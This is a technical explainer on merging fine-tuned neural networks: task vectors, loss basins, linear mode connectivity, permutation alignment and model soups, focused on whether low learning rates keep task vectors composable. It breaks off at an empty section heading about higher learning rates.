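# Staying in the pre-training basin during fine-tuning: why low learning rates keep task vectors composable

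## Fine-tuning, task vectors and loss basins: the background

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine what each network computes. Usually the networks all began as copies of one pre-trained model. For example, one copy may have learned to recognise traffic signs and another to classify satellite images. Merging them produces a model of the original size that can do both tasks, with no further training. It is not obvious that this should work, because a network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, and averaging two good sets of weights could easily produce a bad set.

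The usual explanation for why model merging works is geometric. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) attributes merging's success mainly to the shared starting point, because fine-tuning a pre-trained model typically changes the weights so little that every copy stays in the same low-loss region, or basin, where averaging does little harm. This seems to imply that the learning rate should be kept low, since it sets the size of each training step. That advice combines several ideas that people often treat as one, and resolving most of the disagreement about it requires separating them.

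### Training and fine-tuning

We can write a network's weights as one long list θ. If the network has a hundred million weights, θ is a point in a space of a hundred million dimensions. A loss function L assigns each point a number that measures how badly the network with those weights performs on some data, so lower is better. People commonly picture this as a landscape in which position represents the weights and height represents the loss.

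The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of that landscape in every direction, one entry per weight. Training by gradient descent repeats a small step downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇L(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the weights follow a noisy path. The learning rate also changes over the run according to a schedule. A common schedule raises η from near zero to a peak over a short warm-up, then lowers it along half a cosine wave. When a single learning rate is quoted for a run, it is normally the peak.

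Fine-tuning follows the same procedure, but it starts from the pre-trained weights, θ₀, instead of random ones and minimises the loss on one task. The resulting model is called an expert. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025), a paper on merging without access to training data, describes typical fine-tuning as using a small learning rate for a limited number of iterations. Its argument that the inputs to each layer barely change during fine-tuning depends on both being small.

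### Task vectors and merged models

The expert's weights minus the pre-trained weights form the task vector:

τ = θ − θ₀

The name comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, who added, subtracted and rescaled such vectors to change what a model can do. If a certain weight is 0.500 in the pre-trained model, 0.504 in the first expert and 0.499 in the second, the corresponding entries of the two task vectors are +0.004 and −0.001. With K experts, the merged model is

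θ(λ) = θ₀ + Σ λₖ τₖ

where the sum runs over the K tasks and each scaling coefficient λₖ sets how much of a task vector goes in. In practice λ is often the same for every task, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying values on held-out data.

Plain averaging of the experts is a special case. Set every λₖ to 1/K and the pre-trained weights cancel:

θ₀ + (1/K) Σ (θₖ − θ₀) = θ₀ + (1/K) Σ θₖ − θ₀ = (1/K) Σ θₖ

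For the weight above, averaging gives 0.5015, and adding both task vectors in full (λ = 1) gives 0.503. The average of two experts lies on the straight line between them, but the full sum lies off that line, twice as far from θ₀ in the same direction. Findings about the line therefore don't directly apply to the sum.

A merge is a success if each task survives it. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, makes this exact. A set of task vectors is composable, to within a tolerance ε and for given scaling coefficients, if

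Lₖ(θ(λ)) ≤ Lₖ(θₖ) + ε for every task k

The definition requires that, on each task, the merged model's loss exceed that of the task's own expert by no more than ε. Moayedikia points out that task vectors equal to zero satisfy this perfectly, even though the experts have learned nothing. Interference is the increase in a task's loss in the merged model caused by the other tasks' weight changes.

### Loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

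To find out whether two models can be averaged, researchers walk along the straight line between them and watch the loss. At a fraction α of the way from θ₁ to θ₂ the weights are (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. The loss barrier compares the loss there with what one would get by interpolating the two models' own losses, and takes the largest difference over all α between 0 and 1:

barrier = max { L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }

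As an invented example, suppose the first model has a loss of 0.20, the second has a loss of 0.30, and the models in between have the following losses.

| α | Loss of the in-between model | Interpolation of the two losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.225 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.40 and occurs at the midpoint, where plain averaging would put the merged model. If the loss at the midpoint had been 0.18, with no rise elsewhere on the line, the barrier would have been zero and the average would have been better than either parent. The barrier does not measure that gain because it is the maximum difference along the line, which cannot be negative when the difference is always zero at the two ends.

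Definitions vary a little. *Manifold Metric* (2024) and *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) use the one above. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) uses an older version, which subtracts the mean of the two endpoints' errors from the highest error on the line. Song and Zheng subtract the worse endpoint's loss, which would give 0.35 in the example.

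The choice of definition hardly matters for two models of equal quality, and *BUMP* (2026) restates the older one with that condition. It does matter for experts on different tasks. If the loss rises evenly from 0.10 at one model to 0.50 at the other, the line between them has no bump. But the highest loss on the line is 0.50, at the second model, so subtracting the mean endpoint loss of 0.30 gives a "barrier" of 0.20. An expert on satellite images may well be like the second model when scored on traffic signs.

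Two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. The cutoff is a convention; Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted a rise in error of under 2% as no barrier. Curved low-loss paths are much easier to find and can join networks that started from different random weights, whereas the straight line between such networks often has a severe barrier at its midpoint, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) recounts. Averaging two models' weights gives a point on the straight line between them, so a curved low-loss path does not ensure that the averaged model has low loss.

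### What counts as a basin

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) pointed out that the literature uses "basin" loosely for any area of fairly low loss. They define a basin more strictly, as a convex set of weights across which the loss is nearly constant and beyond which it rises. Convex means that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

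Few researchers check all this directly. They usually test the line between two models and, if they find no barrier, count the models as sharing a basin. Kwok and colleagues say explicitly that this is a shortcut, since a convex basin implies linear connectivity, but inferring a convex basin from linear connectivity takes extra assumptions. This matters for merging because the average of three experts lies in the middle of a triangle whose sides are the three connecting lines, and low loss along every side does not guarantee low loss in the middle.

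A basin belongs to one loss function. Each task has its own loss function, and so its own landscape over the same space of weights, which means a step that lowers the loss on one task may raise it on another. Results from Ilharco and colleagues show how much these landscapes can differ. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image tasks separately. Average accuracy on those tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, but average accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark that was not among the eight, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%.

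Whether two experts "share a basin" depends on which loss is measured. When the experts come from different tasks, a useful merged model needs a low loss on both, so testing it on one task is not enough. The "pre-training basin" is the basin where models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually end up. The pre-trained weights themselves can still have a high loss on the new task, and an accuracy of 48.3% suggests that they did here. There can also be more than one such basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) concluded from language tasks that fine-tuning a pre-trained model may tend to lead to one of a small set of basins.

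### How far a low learning rate can travel

The advice to keep the learning rate low is meant to control where the expert ends up in weight space. How the rate affects that outcome depends on the number of steps, the displacement (the distance between the expert and θ₀) and the shape of the loss landscape.

After a single step of plain gradient descent, the task vector is −η∇L(θ₀), the negative gradient times the learning rate, so halving the learning rate halves the displacement. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) starts its analysis from this expression. After many steps, no such simple rule relates the learning rate to the displacement, because the gradient changes along the way.

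Most fine-tuning today uses Adam or a variant of it, and with these a rough ceiling is easy to work out. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, divide a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The size of the gradient cancels, and the ratio is usually no larger than about 1. Each step therefore moves each weight by at most about η, however steep the slope. (There is an exception for a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step. With the default settings it can move by about 3.2η.)

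Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for 2,000 steps at a peak rate of 1e-5, that is 0.00001, with 200 steps of warm-up followed by cosine decay. The ceiling on a weight's total movement is the sum of the rates over all steps. Over a linear warm-up the rate averages half its peak, and over the cosine decay it does so again:

200 × 0.5 × 1e-5 + 1,800 × 0.5 × 1e-5 = 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01

A weight can move by at most about 0.01 over the run. The optimizer, AdamW, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but with weight decay set to 0.1, this adds up to about 0.1% of the weight's value.

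A weight would reach the ceiling only if all 2,000 steps were full-sized and in the same direction. If each step were equally likely to be up or down, the typical movement would be the square root of the sum of the squared rates, or about 0.0003, which is nearly forty times smaller than the ceiling. Real weights presumably fall somewhere in between. Even small movements can produce a large distance in weight space, because that distance combines all the weights. If each of a hundred million weights moved by 0.01, the displacement would be 100.

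The same sum shows that the displacement depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate. With a schedule of the same shape, a peak of 1e-6 over 20,000 steps has the same ceiling of 0.01, and so does a peak of 1e-4 over 200 steps. With a peak of 1e-6 over 200,000 steps, the ceiling is 0.1, so a long run at a low rate can move the weights further than a short run at a high rate.

Displacement only partly determines whether two models share a basin. For a smooth loss, Song and Zheng bound the excess loss at the midpoint between two models by a quantity that grows with the square of the distance between them, so models that are close enough must be connected. But distant models may also be connected if the loss between them is flat, and a short move in a steep direction can raise the loss more than a long move in a flat one. Kwok and colleagues measured distance and loss barrier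 across many training runs and found them strongly correlated in some settings but not in general.

### Two forms of the claim

The claim that low learning rates keep task vectors composable has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that experts merge poorly above some learning rate, even if each still looks acceptable by itself. This is roughly the advice of Ilharco and colleagues, who recommended more caution with large learning rates when using task vectors than when fine-tuning a single model. The strong form is that merging keeps improving as the learning rate decreases.

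The strong form goes well beyond the weak one. If merged accuracy rises with the learning rate, peaks at a moderate value and then falls, that supports the weak form but refutes the strong one. *CABS+* (2026) reports this pattern, with accuracy peaking at a learning rate of 2e-5 and lower at 5e-5.

Taken literally, the strong form is also trivially false, because at a learning rate of zero every task vector is zero and the merged model is just the pre-trained one, which is Moayedikia's loophole again. To be worth testing, the claim must be limited to learning rates at which the experts learn their tasks, and "better" must refer to both the merged model's performance and how little it loses relative to its experts.

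An experimenter comparing learning rates can train every expert for the same number of steps, but the low-rate experts will then have moved less and may have learned less, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rate from that of undertraining. Another option is to train each expert until it fits its data about equally well, which takes more steps at a low rate. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (Zhang, Theus and colleagues, 2025) uses this second design to fine-tune CLIP. It removes most of the undertraining problem, but the low-rate experts no longer necessarily stay closer to θ₀, which was the reason for expecting them to merge well.

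## 2018–2020: fine-tuned copies of one model turn out to share a basin

Until 2018, researchers usually pictured trained networks in separate valleys of the loss landscape. That year, two groups independently discovered curved low-loss paths between networks trained from different random weights.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, connected two separately trained networks by a path with one adjustable bend. They kept the networks fixed and trained the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path, computing the gradient of the loss there, and moving the bend to lower that loss. In one test, they used two VGG-16 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each network had a test error of about 7%. The error reached 90% on the straight line between them, no better than guessing,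 but never exceeded 7.01% on a smooth curve. For a 158-layer residual network, the error peaked at 80% on the line and 6.24% on the curve.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same conclusion with a method from molecular physics. The method places a chain of points between two networks and moves each point toward lower loss, at right angles to the chain. Along these paths, the error of the deep networks rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* has since extended the finding to an image generator and a small CLIP model.

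Averaging needs the straight line, though, and low-loss straight lines turned up only between networks that had more in common.

### How much training two networks must share

Frankle and colleagues knew of one earlier example. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) had trained small networks from the same random weights on separate parts of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found constant test error on the line between them. Frankle and colleagues wanted to know whether this held for larger networks and, if not, how much training the two networks would have to share. Their procedure has four steps:

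1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same data, but with the examples in a different random order and with different random distortions of the images.
4. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the two finished copies.

They repeated this for many values of k. With k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. For every network except the smallest, the error on the line between these copies rose to the level of random guessing. As k grew, the barrier shrank and then vanished.

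| Network and dataset | Branching point at which the barrier vanishes | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Start | 0% | Untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

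An epoch is one pass through the training data. These figures are for test error. On the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 vanished only at a later branching point, and the barrier for Inception-v3 did not vanish at any branching point tested.

Copies that branch later also have less time to drift apart, which might have produced the whole pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues reran ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and gave every copy a full-length run, with the learning rate schedule restarted from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. Restarting the schedule put the copies back at 0.1, the rate at which these networks had begun training, yet copies that branched late enough still ended up linearly connected. (Rates for ordinary gradient descent are on a different scale from the 1e-5 typical with Adam.) So in this setting, two networks that branched late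 enough could share a basin without a low learning rate.

The copies could be far apart and still share a basin. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between two linearly connected copies was more than half the distance a network travels over its whole training. For Inception-v3 it was about half, and for ResNet-50 about a quarter. These basins are therefore wide, at least along the lines between solutions.

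There is some evidence that the learning rate matters more early in training. Frankle and colleagues also ran the procedure on pruned networks, including a VGG-16 in which they kept 1.5% of the weights and reset them to their initial values. A barrier separated two copies that branched at the start of training when the rate was 0.1 from the first step, but not when it rose to 0.1 over the first 30,000 steps. The peak rate was the same, so the difference must come from how the rate reached it. The result is a weak basis for recommendations about fine-tuning, because these networks were heavily pruned and trained from scratch. But it is a reason to doubt that the peak rate alone determines whether two runs stay connected.

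Two fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained model resemble the copies in these experiments because they branch after a long stretch of shared training. If the first 20% of training is enough to determine the basin, a complete pre-training run should be more than enough. The analogy is imperfect, because the copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiments kept training on the same data, whereas fine-tuning switches to new data and so to a different loss landscape.

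### Fine-tuned models on the same line

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the case where the dataset changes after pre-training. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on four target datasets, each cut to 50,000 training images. One was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which the network had to detect five conditions. The other three were the photographs, clipart and quick hand drawings from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in different styles. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each dataset from random weights.

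They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned models, and some models on the line between them did slightly better than both ends. On the photographs, test error along the line averaged 21.1%, with an average deviation of less than 0.4 percentage points. They found a clear barrier between two models trained from random weights. It was only slightly smaller when both runs started from the same random weights, which agrees with Frankle and colleagues' earlier result at k = 0.

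The fine-tuned models also ended up closer together in weight space:

| Target data | Distance between two fine-tuned models | Distance between two models from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clipart | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

The X-ray results suggest that closeness does not explain why the fine-tuned models connect. The distance between the two fine-tuned models was not very different from the distance between the two random-start models, yet only the random-start pair had a clear barrier. By another measure in the same paper, on a different scale, the fine-tuned X-ray models had moved further from their starting weights than the random-start models had (4,984 against 4,174).

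The fine-tuned and random-start models differed more sharply in their features, the patterns their layers respond to. Neyshabur and colleagues compared features using centered kernel alignment, a score that runs from 0 for unrelated features to 1 for equivalent ones. On the X-rays, two fine-tuned models scored 0.82 after the first block of layers and 0.16 after the last, while two random-start models scored 0.009 and 0.04 at the same points. On clipart, the first-layer score was 0.43 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.003 for the random-start pair. Fine-tuned models evidently keep much of what they inherited from pre-training, especially in the early layers.

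Neyshabur and colleagues also argued that fine-tuned models make similar mistakes, but their numbers on this point are less convincing. On clipart, only one of two fine-tuned models was right on 1,203 test images, compared with 1,631 for two random-start models. But the random-start models made many more mistakes in total. About 16% of each fine-tuned model's mistakes were on images its partner got right, compared with about 13% for the random-start pair.

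Neyshabur and colleagues did not set out to study the learning rate, but they did try rates of 0.1 and 0.02. Fine-tuning generally did better at 0.02, and at 0.1 it failed to converge on the X-rays. Training from random weights did better at 0.1 on the three DomainNet sets. These results concern how well individual models learn. The barrier plots compare the two rates only for X-ray models trained from random weights, so they don't show whether fine-tuning at the higher rate would have left the basin.

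The paper established that two fine-tuning runs on the same target task usually share a basin. In an appendix, Neyshabur and colleagues also came close to merging models fine-tuned on different data. They interpolated between a model fine-tuned on clipart and one fine-tuned on photographs, which they could do because the DomainNet styles have the same 345 classes. Accuracy on both clipart and photographs rose in the middle of the line, and they concluded that all their fine-tuned DomainNet models lie in one basin.

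But they did not add task vectors or combine tasks with different labels, such as X-ray diagnosis and clipart. They also found that the loss soon rose when they extended the line past the two fine-tuned models, so both models were near the edge of the basin. This suggests caution about adding task vectors. The full sum of two task vectors is not on that line, and they did not test its direction. Model soups, which average many models fine-tuned on one task, were a more direct application and followed in 2022. The first reports of fine-tuned language models that do not connect also appeared that year.

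### Are separately trained networks only out of order?

A natural reading of these results is that pre-training leads the model to one basin among many, and that models from other starts are in other basins. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) offered a different explanation for the barriers.

The neurons within a layer have no natural order. If we swap two of them and carry their incoming and outgoing weights along, the network computes exactly the same function, but its weights are now a different point in weight space. Consider a network with two hidden neurons that computes

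f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

The incoming weights are +1 and −1. Swapping the neurons gives −1 and +1, and the output is still |x|. Averaging the two networks makes both incoming weights 0, so the output is 0 for every x, even though the networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

In general, let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons of layer ℓ. The function stays the same if we replace the weights W and biases b as follows:

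W_ℓ → P W_ℓ,  b_ℓ → P b_ℓ,  W_ℓ₊₁ → W_ℓ₊₁ Pᵀ

The next layer undoes the reordering because PᵀP is the identity. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number of such reorderings at about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for a ResNet-50. Nothing makes two runs from different random weights settle on the same ordering.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for almost any two solutions found by ordinary training, some reordering of one network's hidden units removes essentially all of the barrier between them. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture formally and limits it to sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task.

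If the conjecture is right, other runs end up in reordered versions of the pre-training basin, so its location is not special. A shared start would still matter because experts inherit their neurons' roles from the pre-trained model, so neurons in the same position do roughly the same job in each expert. The feature scores of Neyshabur and colleagues fit this explanation well. The concern with fine-tuning at a high learning rate would then be that neurons take on new roles, which displacement measures only indirectly.

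### How well reordering works

Ainsworth and colleagues turned the conjecture into a practical method. Their fastest algorithm reorders model B's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to model A's. Finding the exact best order for all layers at once is intractable for networks of more than two layers, so the algorithm holds the order fixed in every layer but one, finds the best order for that layer, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes and requires no data.

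The barrier disappeared on MNIST and fell by 67% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it disappeared for residual networks much wider than usual, the first such result for two independently trained networks of this type, but not for those of ordinary width. The method found no connection early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, so the ability to connect solutions by reordering must depend on which solutions training reaches, not on the architecture alone.

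The conjecture may still hold despite these failures, because the algorithm could have missed a suitable reordering among the far too many to check, but the failures limit its practical value. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reported that a notable barrier remains between convolutional networks after reordering, and that training at large learning rates seems to find genuinely diverse solutions. If so, a high learning rate can separate networks in ways that no reordering can undo.

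Results from 2025 are stronger. *Git Re-Basin* had suggested that symmetries other than reordering might be involved, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) confirms this for vision transformers, the type of network that many CLIP models use for images. Its method searched over a broader set of transformations that leave the network's function unchanged, and cut the barrier between independently trained models to zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A barrier of 0.45 remained when the method used only reorderings in the residual path, the channel that carries information from layer to layer. The transformers were small, with 256 numbers representing each image patch, so this does not show that two large pre-trained models can be aligned. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks is enough to make the merged model match the originals,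 without any reordering.

So a shared start is not strictly necessary for averaging two networks, but it makes averaging much easier, particularly with more than two models, because any number of experts fine-tuned from one checkpoint start out aligned. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence concerned pairs. For any two networks there is a reordering that connects them, but there may be no single reordering that connects a network to all the others. The many-model version of Git Re-Basin aligns each network with the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this average may not lie in any basin, since the networks in it are not yet aligned. It proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes more computation.

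Merging networks trained on different tasks is harder still. The conjecture covers only networks trained on the same task, and the closest experiment in *Git Re-Basin* used two networks trained on different mixtures of the same hundred classes. After reordering, their average had a lower test loss than either network but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than an ensemble of the two. Reordering also doesn't give independently trained networks a shared starting point θ₀ to subtract, so one can average their weights but has no pair of task vectors to add.

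## 2022: averaging and adding fine-tuned weights, and the first warnings about high learning rates

Neyshabur and colleagues had mostly averaged two fine-tuned models at a time, and some of the averages were slightly better than both. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a practical method. People usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the copy that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the weights of several copies and called the result a model soup.

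### Soups of models trained on one task

Their main experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet 72 times, randomly choosing the learning rate (1e-6 to 1e-4), the number of epochs (four to sixteen), the weight decay and the distortions applied to the images. They tested the fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on five shifted datasets, which show similar objects in less familiar forms such as sketches.

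| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on the shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup (average of all 72) | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (average of 5) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, though clearly better on the shifted datasets. The greedy soup beat the best single model on both. It came close to the ensemble, which has to run every one of its models on each image. Wortsman and colleagues built the greedy soup as follows:

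1. Set aside 2% of the training images and rank the models by their accuracy on them.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Add the next model to the average. Keep it if the soup's accuracy on the held-out images does not fall, and drop it otherwise.
4. Repeat step 3 for every model on the list.

On the held-out images, the greedy soup can't be worse than the best single model. Wortsman and colleagues argue that the procedure also guards against models in a different basin, which they expected mainly at high learning rates. Including such a model would lower the soup's accuracy, so step 3 would drop it. They add that models trained at high rates were less accurate on their own, so they came late in the ranking. The procedure still reached 80.79% when they put the models in random order, so the ranking seems to matter less than the test in step 3.

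The greedy soup procedure excludes any model that lowers the soup's accuracy. Excluding a model trained at a high learning rate therefore does not show whether it is in another basin or is just a poor model.

In the text experiments, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models from the BERT and T5 families 32 times on each of four tasks, at learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3. The uniform soup, which averages all 32 fine-tuned models, did worse than the best single model in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. For the larger BERT model, the best single model scored 88.8 on a test of recognising paraphrases, and the uniform soup scored 15.8. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations. Wortsman and colleagues suggested that the broad range of settings might explain why the uniform soups failed. With ALIGN, another model trained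 on images and text, they used rates no higher than 2e-5, and the uniform soup beat the best single model. That fits a warning about high rates, but the two experiments also differ in almost everything else.

### Low, moderate and high rates

Wortsman and colleagues also measured the error across the plane in weight space defined by the pre-trained CLIP model and two fine-tuned copies. They fine-tuned the first copy at a learning rate of 3e-5. When they fine-tuned the second at 3e-5 or 3e-6, the error formed a bowl whose lowest point was not at any of the three models. When they used 3e-4 for the second copy, the error rose between the two copies. They also report a high barrier at 1e-4, a learning rate they considered too high for fine-tuning with AdamW.

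This is much more direct evidence than the soups provide, because the starting weights and the task were the same in each case and only the runs at higher learning rates produced a barrier. The experiment covers a few pairs of models on one task, so it can't show above what learning rate barriers appear in general.

To see how the learning rate affects averaging more broadly, Wortsman and colleagues drew random pairs from the 72 models, compared each pair's soup with its ensemble, and grouped the pairs by the higher of their two learning rates.

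| Higher rate in the pair | Soup compared with ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Similar | Below the best for both |
| Moderate | Similar | High for both |
| High | Ensemble better | Below the moderate range for both |

The soups were therefore best at moderate rates. This supports the weak form of the claim, that merging suffers above some rate, and counts against the strong form, that lower is always better. However, the models trained at the lowest rates had probably not finished learning, because the number of epochs did not depend on the learning rate, and this could explain why their soups were worse.

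A further result suggests that averaging needs the models to differ. For each of a series of pairs, Wortsman and colleagues computed the merging gain:

gain = Acc(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½[Acc(θ₁) + Acc(θ₂)]

They also measured the angle between the two task vectors. The gain from averaging tended to be larger when the angle was closer to 90 degrees, and using different learning rates, random seeds or image distortions for the two models widened the angle. They included only learning rates below 1e-4, because at higher rates accuracy drops along the line between the two models, so the relation holds among models that already share a basin. This makes sense because two identical models have an angle of zero and gain nothing from averaging. Keeping every copy as close as possible to θ₀ would protect against barriers but could also leave little to gain.

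Figures from an appendix illustrate this trade-off. Wortsman and colleagues trained three models at a learning rate of 1e-5 and three at 3e-5, each for ten epochs. The models in each group differed in how strongly their training images were distorted. The gains below are calculated from the models' accuracies.

| | Rate 1e-5 | Rate 3e-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: mean of the three models | 78.68% | 78.11% |
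| ImageNet: soup | 80.08% | 80.24% |
| ImageNet: merging gain | 1.40 points | 2.13 points |
| Shifted datasets: mean of the three models | 47.11% | 43.50% |
| Shifted datasets: soup | 49.75% | 47.97% |
| Shifted datasets: merging gain | 2.64 points | 4.47 points |

The higher rate gave worse single models but a larger gain from merging them. On ImageNet the two effects roughly cancelled, and the 0.16-point difference between the soups is too small to mean much with three models each. On the shifted datasets the lower rate still gave the better soup, despite a smaller gain from merging.

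### When averaging weights works like averaging predictions

An ensemble often beats all its members because they make different mistakes. If a soup behaves like an ensemble of the same models, it should beat them too. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximate condition for this with two models, θ₁ and θ₂, mixed in proportions 1 − α and α.

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The ensemble averages the two models' logits. The soup averages the weights first and computes the logits from those. If the logits changed at a constant rate along the line from θ₁ to θ₂, both methods would give the same answer, so any difference comes from how the logits bend along the line. Write f for the logits and δ for θ₂ − θ₁. If the bend is about the same everywhere on the line, then

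f_ens − f_soup ≈ ½α(1 − α) δᵀ∇²f δ

where ∇²f contains the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss with respect to the logits gives the approximate difference in loss. Wortsman and colleagues then used the chain rule to replace the bend of the logits with the bend of the loss itself, which leaves a correction term:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½α(1 − α) [ −d²L_soup/dα² + E Var(Δf) ]

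A positive result means that the ensemble is better. (The full version also rescales the logits by a constant so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.)

The first term in the brackets depends on the curvature of the loss along the line. If the loss forms a bowl, its second derivative is positive, and the minus sign makes the term favour the soup. If the loss forms a hump, as at a barrier, the term favours the ensemble. If the loss is flat, the term is close to zero.

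In the second term, Δf is the difference between the two models' logits for each class. The variance is over classes, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities, and E averages it over the data. A variance cannot be negative, so this term never favours the soup. It is small if the two models give similar logits or if the soup is confident, with nearly all its probability on one class.

In an invented example with two classes, the second model's logit for the first class is 2 higher than the first model's, and their logits for the second class are equal. If the soup gives each class a probability of 50%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1. At the midpoint, ½α(1 − α) is 1/8, so this term adds 0.125 to the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. If the soup instead gives one class a probability of 99%, the variance is about 0.04 and the term adds only 0.005. So even when the path between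 two models is flat, their soup can do worse than their ensemble on inputs where the models differ and the soup's prediction is uncertain.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs drawn from the pre-trained model and copies fine-tuned at 1e-6, 1e-5 and 1e-4. Once they excluded the models trained at 1e-4, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and usually had the right sign. They had not expected it to be accurate at 1e-4, because those models were far from the pre-trained weights. The approximation therefore helps explain why soups work at low and moderate learning rates, but explains little about how they fail at high ones.

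### Adding task vectors from different tasks

The soups described so far combine models that learned the same task. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the pre-trained CLIP model with six experts, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset at a learning rate of 3e-5. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so they could keep the text encoder fixed and average only the image encoders. On CIFAR-100, which none of the experts had trained on, the soup beat the pre-trained model by 6.4 percentage points.

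Ilharco and colleagues extended this to adding task vectors and measured how well the merged model did on the experts' own tasks. They used eight image tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Because some tasks are harder than others, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of that task's expert, so 100% means the merged model matches the expert.

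When Ilharco and colleagues merged two experts, the merged model kept 98.9% of the experts' accuracy, averaged over all possible pairs. With all eight task vectors, the best merged model kept 91.2%. Average accuracy over the eight tasks still rises as more vectors are added, as they emphasise, because each new vector brings in a task that the model had not been fine-tuned for. But the model keeps a smaller share of the experts' accuracy on the merged tasks with eight vectors than with two, so the interference, which is mild for a pair, is no longer negligible for eight.

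To explain why the task vectors combine so well, Ilharco and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most of the values were between 0.01 and 0.03, or angles of 88 to 89 degrees, and the largest was 0.18, or about 80 degrees. The higher values came from related tasks, such as two sets of satellite images, or digit recognition and traffic signs. They speculated that the vectors interfere little when added because they are nearly at right angles.

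That may be part of the explanation, but near-right angles are weak evidence because almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. For random directions in a hundred million dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.0001, so task vectors are much more aligned than chance would predict. Even at right angles, two vectors can change the network's output on the same images. The angle also does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it cannot by itself explain why a higher learning rate should make merging worse, unless the rate also changes the directions.

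### What happened when the learning rate rose

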